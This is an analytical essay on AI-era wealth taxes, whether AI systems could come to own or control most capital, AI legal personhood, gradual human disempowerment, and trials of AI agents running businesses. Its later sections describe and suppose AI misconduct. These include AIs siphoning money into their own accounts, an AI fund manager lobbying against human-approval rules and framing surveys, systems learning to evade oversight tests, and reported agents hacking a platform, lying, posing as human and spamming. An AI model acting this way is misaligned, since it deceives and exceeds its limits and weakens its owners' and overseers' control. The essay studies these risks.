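In June, Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would make large AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, had already proposed a one-time tax of this kind. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that a public fund would hold and vote the shares, under a seven-member board that the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. The fund could pay out 5% of its value a year, which Sanders expected to provide about $1,000 for each American.

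LPE Project's *What a tax on AI can teach the left* values the stake at $7 trillion. Five per cent of that, divided among 340 million people, is about $1,030. The dividend would therefore use up nearly all the money, although the bill also promises to spend some on housing, education and health care. More immediately, the fund couldn't sell its shares, so it would depend on companies that mostly don't make a profit to pay it dividends. For the first few years, Americans might own half of the AI industry and receive very little from it. They would still have voting rights, which Sanders wants used to block decisions that would harm the public.

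The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, and it could face constitutional challenges, according to a congressional report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). But the idea of a public stake has support well beyond the left. Donald Trump has said that "pieces could be given to the American public". OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Amodei has suggested a basic income or "universal capital accounts" if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. A government that owned a large part of an AI company would find it harder to regulate the company strictly or let it fail.

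A House bill introduced in August would make AI companies pay either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the rates would rise automatically if unemployment went above 5%, and that the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care. At 3%, a company with $100 billion in revenue would pay about $9 for each American, so the tax would have to be much higher to replace many wages. Unemployment may be the wrong trigger for raising the rates, since it stayed low this year while real pay fell. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes another bill, from Senator Mark Kelly, that would tax technology companies to address job losses.

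Polls suggest that voters like such ideas. Ramzanali cites one in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. He also cites a survey for Working Families Power, a group that campaigns for workers, in which 69% of working-class voters wanted to tax large corporations that replace workers with AI.

In November, Californians rejected Proposition 40, which would have charged billionaires a one-time 5% tax on most of their wealth, including their shares in companies. Opponents had argued that it would drive the rich out of the state, according to Kaplow (2026) in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*. Voters also passed Proposition 42, which billionaires had put on the ballot and which makes future wealth taxes harder to introduce (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and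 won new protections*).

Billionaires spent $378 million against California's proposed wealth tax, and its opponents outspent its supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). This was cheap for them, since the tax on a single $8 billion fortune could have come to $400 million. The tax's defeat counts against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that the rich have little political influence, though nobody can know how the vote would have gone without the money. Voters may have rejected the tax because they believed billionaires would leave, and leaving a state is easier than leaving a country.

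The same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026), so they weren't opposed to all redistribution. But an income tax can miss the richest people. The French economist Gabriel Zucman finds that they keep their profits in holding companies and so report little personal income. In France, the middle classes pay about 50% of their income in all taxes and the ultra-rich pay 13%, according to his figures in a review republished by UTS, an Australian university. He proposes that anyone with more than $100 million should pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. Billionaires' wealth grows by about 6% a year on average, so a 2% tax would take a third of that growth, but only a fifteenth if returns rose to 30%.

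The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028. Irwin and colleagues want new taxes passed before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. By the pessimists' reasoning, this is good advice, because workers can still strike and most tax still comes from their wages. But most households still have a pay cheque, so they have little urgent need for a share in the machines.

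## Could machines come to own most of the wealth?

Even if governments gave every citizen a share in the machines, human ownership might not last. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that humans could enter a fully automated economy owning all of its capital and still lose their dominant share, without anyone breaking the law or starting a war. In this scenario, human fortunes would grow quickly, but those of AI systems would grow faster, and the human share would dwindle over decades or centuries.

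This would be *relative disempowerment*, in which humans stay rich but lose their share of wealth and influence. *Absolute disempowerment* is worse, because people can no longer get what they need.

### Four ways to lose a share

Millidge compares future humans to Europe's landed aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution, the aristocrats owned most of the capital, which was mainly farmland, and controlled most governments. They had the money for the large investments that industry needed, yet within a century or two they had become relatively unimportant. His explanation is partly that managers can outmanoeuvre the owners they work for, but it mostly concerns ownership itself.

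In the 18th century, wealth was mostly land. A hundred years later, the fastest-growing wealth was in mills, mines and railways, and families that owned only farms missed that growth. People who own office buildings and car factories today could also miss out if the most valuable capital turns out to be chips, AI models or something nobody has invented yet.

An investor couldn't fully avoid this by buying a small piece of every company, because index funds would miss much of the early growth, as they did with SpaceX and Anthropic. Many early industrialists began with a small loan and a single mill, then paid for the next mill out of profits. They didn't need to sell shares, so outsiders had no way to buy in.

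Millidge also thinks that some gains go to newcomers because the old owners don't know how much newcomers could earn from the property. Landlords knew what a field would yield, so they could charge farmers nearly everything the farmers earned beyond subsistence, but they knew much less about cotton manufacturing. Say a riverside field earns £100 a year as a farm and £1,000 as the site of a mill. A landlord who has never seen a mill's accounts gladly rents it out for £150, and the mill owner keeps the other £850. People who rented machines to AI-run businesses they didn't understand might also charge too little, and the AIs could build up capital from the difference.

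The mill owner puts the £850 towards a second mill, and the profits from that towards a third. Unless the old owners capture all the gains, their share of the new wealth shrinks a little with each round of growth.

### How fast would a leak work?

If a fraction ℓ of human wealth leaks to machines in each round of growth, and nothing ever comes back, the human share after *n* rounds is

(1 − ℓ)ⁿ.

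At 1% a round, the share halves in about 69 rounds. At 5% a round, it halves in about 14.

Millidge calls the rounds "economic generations" and doesn't give their length in years, which makes the numbers hard to interpret. One way to pin them down is to suppose that the leak is a fraction of the yearly return on human capital, and that humans and machines earn the same return *r* and reinvest everything they keep. The human share is then multiplied each year by

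[1 + r(1 − ℓ)] ÷ (1 + r).

| Part of human returns that leaks | Years to halve the human share at a 5% return | At a 30% return | At a 100% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,455 | 300 | 138 |
| 5% | 291 | 60 | 27 |
| 20% | 72 | 15 | 7 |

Millidge is right that faster growth dilutes the human share faster, but if 1% of returns leaked, that share would take longer than a human lifetime to halve, even if capital doubled every year. He thinks the leak could be much larger, because established owners today probably capture less than half of the value that new industries create. If half of the returns leaked, the human share would halve in under six years at a 30% return.

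The formula also assumes that wealth flows only one way, but machines might rent land from people or pay them taxes. If humans lost 1% of their wealth to machines each round while machines lost 3% of theirs to humans, the human share would settle at 3 ÷ (1 + 3), or 75%, however much the economy grew. A fairly small tax on machine wealth could therefore stop the dilution, as long as humans could still collect it.

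### What happened to the aristocrats?

The history partly supports Millidge. By Piketty's estimates, farmland made up more than half of Britain's national capital around 1700 and makes up about 2% or less today. A family that kept its farms and bought nothing else would have lost nearly all of its share of the country's wealth.

But the decline was slow. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. The steep fall came later, when railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. Politics also contributed, since Britain had given many more men the vote by then and started taxing large inheritances heavily in 1894. It is hard to say how far the aristocrats would have fallen if they had kept control of the government.

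Many of them also adapted. The Duke of Bridgewater owned coal mines near Manchester, built a canal in 1761 to carry the coal there, and became one of the richest men in the country. British landowners generally owned the coal under their fields, so they could collect a royalty on every ton without knowing anything about mining. The Grosvenor family owned fields west of London, which became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the present Duke of Westminster still has a fortune of about £10 billion. In Prussia, Guido Henckel von Donnersmarck turned his family's Silesian estates into a coal and steel business and was the second-richest person in the kingdom before the First World War.

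Japan came closest to testing Millidge's second problem. In 1876 the government replaced the hereditary incomes of lords and samurai with bonds. Many of the lords pooled their bonds in a new bank, which helped pay for the country's railways. This gave them a stake in the new economy without having to run it, and it worked for about fifty years, until the bank failed in the financial crisis of 1927.

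These are success stories, and families that went bankrupt are easier to forget. But most of the survivors owned something that industry needed and could not make, such as coal or land in a growing city. If the analogy holds, people who own land, minerals and energy would keep their share of the wealth longer than people who own factories that robots can copy.

### The machines in the mills owned nothing

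The larger problem with the analogy is that the aristocrats lost wealth to other people. Richard Arkwright, a barber and wig-maker, opened a water-powered cotton mill in 1771 and died with a fortune of about half a million pounds. His machines spun the cotton, but he owned them and kept the profits.

An AI system might be able to start a business, as Arkwright did, but like his spinning frames, it has an owner. If the AI is aligned with its owner, it keeps nothing for itself. In the example of the riverside field, the £850 that the landlord failed to collect would go to the owner of the AI that ran the mill. The landlord would get a smaller share, but the total going to humans would not fall.

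One reader made the point to Millidge with an alternative industrial revolution, in which aristocrats who held a certain fraction of the capital also had the complete devotion of the same fraction of industrialists and workers. The reader argued that these aristocrats would have had no trouble keeping up, since their own industrialists would have told them what the field was worth.

This objection defeats the argument as it stands. New forms of capital, untouchable start-ups, leaks and dilution can all take wealth from today's rich, but they only move it to other humans unless some AIs own wealth themselves.

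Millidge partly concedes this. He sees little economic reason to build independent agents rather than obedient ones, because companies want AIs that work for them. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, from malicious people, or from businesses that gradually supervise their AIs less because supervision is expensive. An imperfectly aligned AI might also divert money into accounts it controls. If such AIs took a tenth of 1% of human returns, the theft alone would take about 3,000 years to halve the human share of wealth at a 30% annual return. Small-scale embezzlement therefore matters mainly if the stolen money then grows much faster than human money.

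### How could an AI hold wealth?

The direct way for machines to own wealth is to become *legal persons*, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court in their own names. Companies are legal persons, although nobody thinks they have feelings. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) distinguishes this "juristic" personhood, which exists for convenience, from the "natural" personhood of beings who deserve rights. It traces the juristic kind to a commentary that Pope Innocent IV wrote in 1250 about the rights of monasteries. Legislators could therefore let AIs own things without first deciding whether AIs are conscious.

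Under Roman law, enslaved people could not own anything, but a master could let one of them manage and trade with a fund called the *peculium*. The fund legally belonged to the master, but the manager often treated it as his own, and some managers bought their freedom with it. Companies that give an AI agent a bank account and let it keep its profits as working capital may gradually end up with a similar arrangement. They could always take the money back, but might rarely do so while the agent was making a profit.

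Machines might also control wealth through a company with no human members. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described how someone might set up a limited liability company (LLC), write rules that bind it to follow an AI's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The LLC would remain a legal person. Many American states dissolve an LLC that goes about 90 days without a member, so this might not work, although two LLCs that owned each other could perhaps avoid the rule.

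Trusts can also exist without human owners. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia and his family put all of its voting shares into a trust that has no human beneficiary and exists to protect the company's values. Some American states allow such trusts to last forever. A rich enthusiast could set one up to run and expand a particular AI system. A human or a company would have to act as trustee, but the trust's rules could require the trustee to follow the AI's advice.

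Finally, a human can hold the wealth on paper. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot, and its fans later sent it cryptocurrency worth far more. Andy Ayrey, who created the chatbot, looks after the money. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) describes an AI called Manfred that is supposed to have its own company, tax number and bank account. But American banks must check the identity documents of a business account's owners, and Manfred has no passport. Unless the bank made an exception, a human's documents opened the account. (BlockEden sells blockchain services, so its account deserves some caution.)

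Setting up such a business now takes little effort. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (May 2026) announced that the financial company Meow would let an AI agent form an LLC and open its bank account in a single conversation. He described this as a business "that holds its own money". However, Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* recommends that the operator's parent company own the agent's LLC, so a human still ultimately owns everything.

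An AI that uses a human front to hold its money has little security, because the human can spend it. The arrangement would be more reliable if the AI could reward the human for cooperating or controlled the passwords.

### What does the law allow?

American states have mostly moved to keep AIs from becoming legal persons. Idaho passed a ban in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026. The word "person" in its laws no longer includes AI, software or any type of machine, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

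Other states may join them. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no further action after 21 April. The bill's sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). In Kentucky, a state representative proposed a law in September that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

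These bans are probably less durable than they look, since a legislature can repeal an ordinary law whenever it likes. Hoel and Aguirre call the situation "unstable". The Regulatory Review overstates the laws' permanence when it complains that they settle the question for good, with no date for reconsidering it.

They also leave most of the indirect routes open. A ban on treating software as a person does not affect a company that follows the software's decisions, because the company is already a legal person. The Oklahoma bill explicitly leaves the status of corporations unchanged, according to the tracking site BillTrack50. A pending Ohio bill goes further. Its sponsor, quoted in an article on the Ohio House website, said that AIs could not be "officers, property holders, employees, or employers". That would stop an AI from formally running a company, but a human director could still follow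 an AI's advice every time.

Delaware may go the other way. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) propose an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent would manage day to day. Nay runs Norm Ai, which is leading the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. At the agent's direction, an AIC could hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court.

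An AIC would still have an owner, a single member that could be a person or another organisation and would have to provide enough capital. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it, AICs could not go into banking, and the programme would end after 30 months. So the AI would manage the wealth without owning it. But because the member would not have to be human, whether people ultimately owned the wealth would depend largely on whether the final law let one AIC own another, and on who had to be at the top of the chain.

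Hoel and Aguirre fear that such companies could gradually lead to human disempowerment, and they want a natural person in control of every AI system. The Delaware plan keeps ownership with humans but comes close to removing them from control. If thousands of AICs operated without trouble for 30 months, legislators might well see the human member as a formality.

The plan matters because so many companies use Delaware law. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. In mid-November the proposal was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature. It would keep many records of the companies it covers out of reach of freedom-of-information requests, making it harder for outsiders to see who was really in charge. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning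 Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October to ask for documents.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who have an interest in saying so, warn that AI-run businesses will move offshore if the United States doesn't give them a legal home. The worry is reasonable because states and countries usually recognise companies from elsewhere. One permissive island could let AI-owned companies buy property almost anywhere unless other governments refused to deal with them.

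### Would people grant AIs rights?

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists at the Vatican against giving AI systems rights or legal personality. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him as saying that machines are instruments, not persons. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports his concern that such rights could obscure human responsibility. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, quotes him in *Report from the Vatican* (2026) as saying that the future of AI "is not pre-determined".

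Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that legal identity would make responsibility clearer, because anyone an AI harmed would have a company to sue. Both sides have a point. If an AIC with $1 million of capital did $20 million of damage, its victims would know whom to sue, but they would recover at most $1 million unless the member had committed fraud or put in too little capital.

People might also want to give AIs rights for the AIs' own sake. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems that have subjective experiences. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, 20% that they will exist by 2030, and 65% by 2100. They also expected digital minds to claim rights widely and people to disagree sharply about whether to believe them. According to its report, the survey may have attracted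 people who already found the idea plausible.

A larger group gave a similar answer. The Regulatory Review cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance of AI systems having some form of "inner experience" within a decade.

These forecasts are weaker evidence about ownership than they might seem, because having experiences is neither necessary for owning property (companies own it without having any) nor sufficient (cows almost certainly have experiences but own nothing). Belief in digital minds would give campaigners a reason to demand property rights for AIs. Even without that belief, AIs might get those rights because it was convenient for business, and voters might refuse either way.

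### Why machine owners might outgrow human ones

Mowshowitz argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, because the AIs that seek the best returns will get them. He finds it funny that Trammell and Patel worry about the growing wealth of charitable foundations, which at least have human trustees, but don't mention AIs.

An AI owner would have no children to provide for and no retirement to enjoy. It would have to pay for chips and electricity, but that might cost very little compared with a large fortune. It could therefore reinvest nearly everything. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all capital and do reinvest everything:

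| Return on human capital | Part of it that humans reinvest | Return on AI capital | Years until AIs own half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 30% | 993 |
| 30% | 90% | 30% | 197 |
| 30% | 80% | 30% | 97 |
| 30% | 90% | 40% | 47 |

If AIs only save more than humans do, their share of wealth grows slowly unless humans spend a good deal of their income. A higher return makes much more difference. But it's not obvious why AIs working for themselves would earn more than equally good AIs working for people. A human with an aligned AI investor should be able to earn the 40% return too, and then the AIs' only advantage would be whatever the human spends.

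AIs could still accumulate wealth faster than humans by reinvesting their profits sooner. Suppose capital earns 100% a year. An owner who reinvests the profits once a year doubles her money, while one who reinvests them continuously multiplies it by 2.7. If humans reinvested once a year and AIs did so continuously, AIs that started with 1% of the capital would own half of it in about 15 years. Few people would leave profits idle for a year, and most could tell their own AIs to reinvest automatically. But if human owners or the law insisted that a person approve each large investment, the delay would be costly, and people would have to choose between supervising their investments and keeping pace with the AIs.

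Machines could come to own most of the wealth even if only some of them were thrifty. Some AIs might spend freely on whatever they had been trained to value, but those that reinvested would own a growing share of the wealth. The mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if some people are more patient than others, the most patient will eventually own all the capital, and the same logic would apply to a population of humans and AIs.

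Patience would also change Albrecht's argument that accumulation has to stop somewhere. In the earlier example, human savers stop adding machines once the return falls to 33%, because they want 3% on top of depreciation. AI owners who wanted only 1% would keep building until it fell to 31%. Human savers would then earn less than they wanted and gradually spend their capital. They might live very well while they did so, but their share would go to the AIs.

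### Consumers that the models leave out

Economic models usually assume that only humans consume. Company profits go to human owners, who buy things they want. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who coined the term "gradual disempowerment", points out that this assumption fails if AIs own capital and have goals of their own. Their spending on those goals should then count as consumption, just as a person's spending on a yacht does.

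National statistics would probably not show that machines were coming to own most of the wealth. If an AI-owned company spends its profits on chips, statisticians count the spending as investment because they assume somebody will later enjoy what the chips produce. But if the AI uses the chips to search for ever-larger prime numbers, nobody will enjoy the result except perhaps the AI. Reported investment and growth could reach record highs while a rising share of output went to purposes that no human shared.

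The omission also affects policy. Mowshowitz objects to Tom Holden's idea of taxing consumption rather than wealth, because AIs don't consume in the usual sense, so the tax would fall on humans and help AIs pull ahead. Taxing AI consumption in Kulveit's sense would avoid this, but inspectors would need to know whether an AI had bought a chip to make something for customers or to pursue its own goals.

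Kulveit wants economists who model full automation to say whether the AIs in their models own capital and how they consume. The answers could reverse a model's meaning without changing its equations. In Bond and Kremens's model, for example, the better investors are people, so rapid growth in their consumption means some humans are getting very rich. If those investors were AIs, the same growth might bring humans nothing.

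## Could machines run a society that humans still own?

The retired dentist whose AI agents ran her company owned all of it but made almost none of its decisions. Ordinary shareholders are already in a similar position. Most have never influenced anything a company did, and people who invest through a pension or an index fund often couldn't name five of the companies they own. Shareholders leave the decisions to managers, who could one day be AI systems.

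### Shareholders and managers

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means published a study of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. In 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth, no shareholder owned enough to have much influence, so the managers were in control and chose the candidates for the boards that supervised them.

Shareholders did well anyway. American shares have returned roughly 7% a year after inflation over the past century, though most of the people who owned them never went to a shareholders' meeting. Auditors checked the accounts, courts punished fraud, and managers who held shares themselves wanted the price to go up. If managers ran a company badly, somebody could buy it and fire them.

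Some of this would also work on AI managers. An owner could replace one overnight and read a log of everything it had done. But the threat of prison or the promise of a bonus might not influence an AI, and firing a manager only helps if the next one is different. If three companies supplied the models that ran most businesses, the same flaw could appear in thousands of firms at once, and a replacement might be another copy of the same model.

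Beren Millidge's fifth reason for doubting that human ownership would last is that even secure owners have little power over managers. Managers know the business and think about it all day, while an investor with a small piece of a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge expects AI managers to make this much worse. They could be smarter and faster than their owners, could coordinate with one another, and would run the new industries that human investors understood least. Owners might still stop the worst abuses, but could do little else. On this view, humans could lose control for good long before machines owned most of the wealth.

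The difference in speed alone would be a serious problem. Suppose a company's AI agents make a million decisions a day and its owner checks 96 of them at random, one every five minutes for eight hours.

| How many decisions are bad | Chance that she finds a bad one on a given day | Average wait until she finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 62% | 1.6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 29 years |

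She would soon catch a manager that regularly made bad decisions but would probably miss a single disastrous contract. She could do much better by having a second AI read all the decisions and show her the 96 strangest. Her control would then depend on that second AI. She could test it by planting some bad decisions and seeing whether it reported them, though a clever enough system might learn to recognise the planted ones.

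### How a pension fund might hand over its decisions

Imagine a pension fund that invests $50 billion for 200,000 teachers, or $250,000 each. It might hand over its decisions like this:

| What the AI does | What people do | How people could take the job back |
|---|---|---|
| Writes research on companies | Staff choose what to buy | Ignore the research |
| Recommends each trade | Staff approve nearly all of them | Turn down the recommendations |
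| Trades within set limits | Trustees look at the results every quarter | Hire analysts again, since most have left |
| Proposes its own limits and votes the fund's shares | Trustees approve an annual report that the AI drafted | Relearn skills that nobody has used for years |

This can happen without anyone behaving badly. If the AI earns 8% a year where human staff earned 7%, after 30 years the fund will be 32% larger than it would have been under the staff. Trustees have a legal duty to act in the members' interests, so a trustee who preferred the old method would have to justify leaving the teachers with less money. Staff who occasionally overruled the AI and usually turned out to be wrong would probably stop overruling it.

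By the last row, the teachers still own everything and are richer than they would have been. The trustees can legally change the limits or switch the AI off. But they can't judge whether the AI's reasons for a decision are good, and most of the companies they invest in may have handed their decisions to AI in the same way.

Suppose a government then considers requiring a person to approve every large investment, and the delay would reduce the fund's return by half a percentage point a year. The AI uses the fund's shareholder votes to support companies that lobby against the rule. It is following the trustees' instruction to maximise returns, and it hasn't stolen anything. But nobody asked the teachers, many of whom might have wanted the rule.

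### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about society as a whole. People deliberately steer the economy, culture and the state, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they need people to run. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to pay enough to attract them. As AI replaces people, they lose the influence that comes from being needed, without anyone voting to remove it.

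People do most of the work and most of the buying, so companies have to please them both as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push humans out of decisions as well as jobs, because a firm that waits for a person's approval loses business to one that doesn't. People may also stop learning skills before AI has fully mastered them. A student who expects machines to be better accountants in five years may not start a four-year accounting degree. A law firm that hires no juniors now will have no experienced lawyers in 20 years to check the AI's work.

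Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have only a handful now. An idea that AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated to one another could keep spreading even if it ruined the lives of the people who adopted it. AI companions could also become a large part of many people's social lives and gain a lot of influence over what those people believed.

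A state that runs on automated work can do without its people's taxes and military service, and Kulveit and colleagues add that it could do without human officials too. Human officials can leak a document, delay an order or refuse to carry it out. AI officials might be more honest and efficient, but they might also enforce an unjust law perfectly. If AI drafted the laws as well, they could become too complicated for citizens to understand or challenge.

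All this could make an institution better at its official job but worse for people. The pension fund earns more every year. An AI-run news site might attract more readers, and a tax office might collect more of what people owe. Anyone who judged these institutions by the usual measures would see steady improvement.

### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence in one area would speed up losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and for media that make automation look good. Voters who are fond of their AI companions may support giving AI more authority. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to help them grow.

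People usually repair one institution with another. Voters elect a government that breaks up a monopoly, or journalists expose a corrupt official. That would be much harder if people were losing influence over all their institutions at once. A public that got its news from AI might not hear about the monopoly, and a government that depended on the monopoly's taxes might not want to break it up.

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Suppose human influence falls by one point in one area, and this causes a further loss of *k* points elsewhere, which causes another *k*² points, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total loss is

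1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k).

The original loss doubles if *k* is 0.5 and grows tenfold if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. The paper describes many ways for losses to spread but doesn't estimate how strong they are, so it gives little idea of which case would apply.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the paper includes only feedback that makes things worse, and so describes a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice people form movements, go to court and elect new governments, often before the harm arrives, because they expect it. If each lost point provokes enough opposition to win back *r* points, the formula uses *k* − *r* in place of *k*. With *k* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.6, the total loss is about 1.4 points instead of 10.

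There is already some evidence of opposition. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from this year in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby. Because AI needs more data centres, enough local opposition could slow it down a lot, though it could also push the data centres to places with fewer voters.

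Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues should have included opposition in their argument, but he doesn't show that it would be strong enough to change the outcome. People resist by striking, voting, spending money and persuading one another, and the paper's main claim is that AI would weaken all of these. Opposition might therefore be strongest in the next few years and decline later, even as people had more to oppose.

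He also expects some people to become attached to AI systems and others to turn against them because they feel pressured. It's hard to guess which reaction would be more common. The same person might have both, for example by campaigning against a data centre while using an AI companion at home.

### Children and their parents

Kulveit has separately compared future humans to five-year-olds. A five-year-old has real preferences, but her parents can usually change them. They sometimes use force or tricks, but often they only have to point out a consequence or take her somewhere new. She also tends to pick up their religion and feelings about their country. People who dealt every day with AI systems that knew far more than they did might be in a similar position.

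An economy could give people everything they asked for while AI systems shaped what they asked for, which would make it harder to tell whose wants the economy served.

Suppose the pension fund surveys the teachers about the rule on large investments, and the AI writes the questions. It could describe the rule as a delay that costs each teacher $1,250 a year, or as their last chance to stop a bad deal. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would probably get very different answers, so a ban on lying wouldn't stop the AI from influencing the result.

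Newspapers and advertisers have always influenced people in this way, and adults could ask a rival company's AI, or each other, for a second opinion. Most parents also use their influence for the child's good. But children catch up with their parents in about 15 years, while the gap between humans and AI would probably keep growing.

Kulveit suggests that the law may have to protect adults' minds from some kinds of influence, as it protects children. This is awkward for anyone who thinks adults should decide what is good for them. Still, many countries restrict tobacco advertising and gambling while leaving people free to make most of their own choices, so modest protections seem possible. A system much better at persuasion than any advertiser would probably need much stricter rules.

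### Could the owners take back control?

People can control something without managing it. A taxi passenger who can tell the driver to turn round is in charge of the journey, even if she can't drive. If the dentist asked for 10% of her company's profits instead of 2% and the agents obeyed, she would have all the control she wanted, however little she understood the business. If they instead persuaded her every year to leave the money in the company, it would be much less clear who was in charge.

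Most shareholders today can't give orders like hers, but companies still mostly make money for them. An optimist could reasonably expect this to continue. If pensions fell or AI managers started spending the profits on something absurd, the owners would notice and demand a change, and politicians could win votes by promising one. So for shareholders to lose influence along with everyone else, the harm has to be hard to see or hard for one owner to fix.

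AI could help people see it. An aligned adviser could tell the dentist in plain language that her agents were building a business she would never benefit from. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with other AI systems. They also want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing. They want governments to require human oversight of critical decisions and to tax the revenue that AI generates.

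Aligned advisers would remove most of the information gap that worries Millidge, so this seems to me the best reply to him. But the reply assumes that alignment works, and it doesn't yet work reliably. In July, AI agents that OpenAI had developed hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) lists the attack among the incidents that have worried Silicon Valley since the summer.

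Even an honest adviser couldn't remove the pressure to compete. It might correctly tell the trustees that taking back control would leave the teachers with a quarter less money after 30 years.

The law could keep competition from driving out human approval, though. If only one fund insisted on human approval and lost half a percentage point of return each year, it would be 13% smaller than its rivals after 30 years. If the law made every fund do the same, none would fall behind, and a society 70 times as rich as ours could easily afford to be 13% poorer. Jedlička quotes the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. Refusing a technology is harder when other countries are adopting it, and hardest in a war, when an army that waited for human approval might lose.

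Believers in gradual disempowerment need to show that people would be unable to change course, not just content to leave things as they were. Critics need to show that owners could still use their power after decades of not using it. Hospitals test their backup generators because equipment that sits unused may fail when it is needed. The pension fund could similarly run without AI for one month a year, and if the staff couldn't manage it, the trustees would know they had already lost control. The test would cost about a twelfth of a percentage point of return.

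### AI agents in charge of real businesses

Companies have started testing whether AI agents can run a business. In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published in December, reports that the shop lost money. The AI claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

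Newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The shop still had legal problems, and people could still manipulate it.

Andon Labs, the company that helped Anthropic set up the shop, has since tried larger businesses. In April it gave an agent based on Google's Gemini $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm, with humans making the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May the café had spent over $16,000, some of it on setup, and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink.

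Another of its agents, Luna, received $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco and used the money to sign a lease and hire people, according to *World's first AI store manager*. In August Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers and nothing useful to buy.

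An AI agent lost money even when running an online business, which avoids the problems of a physical shop. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that ran a phone app for 24 hours with its own bank account and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The agent lied, sent spam and lost $447.

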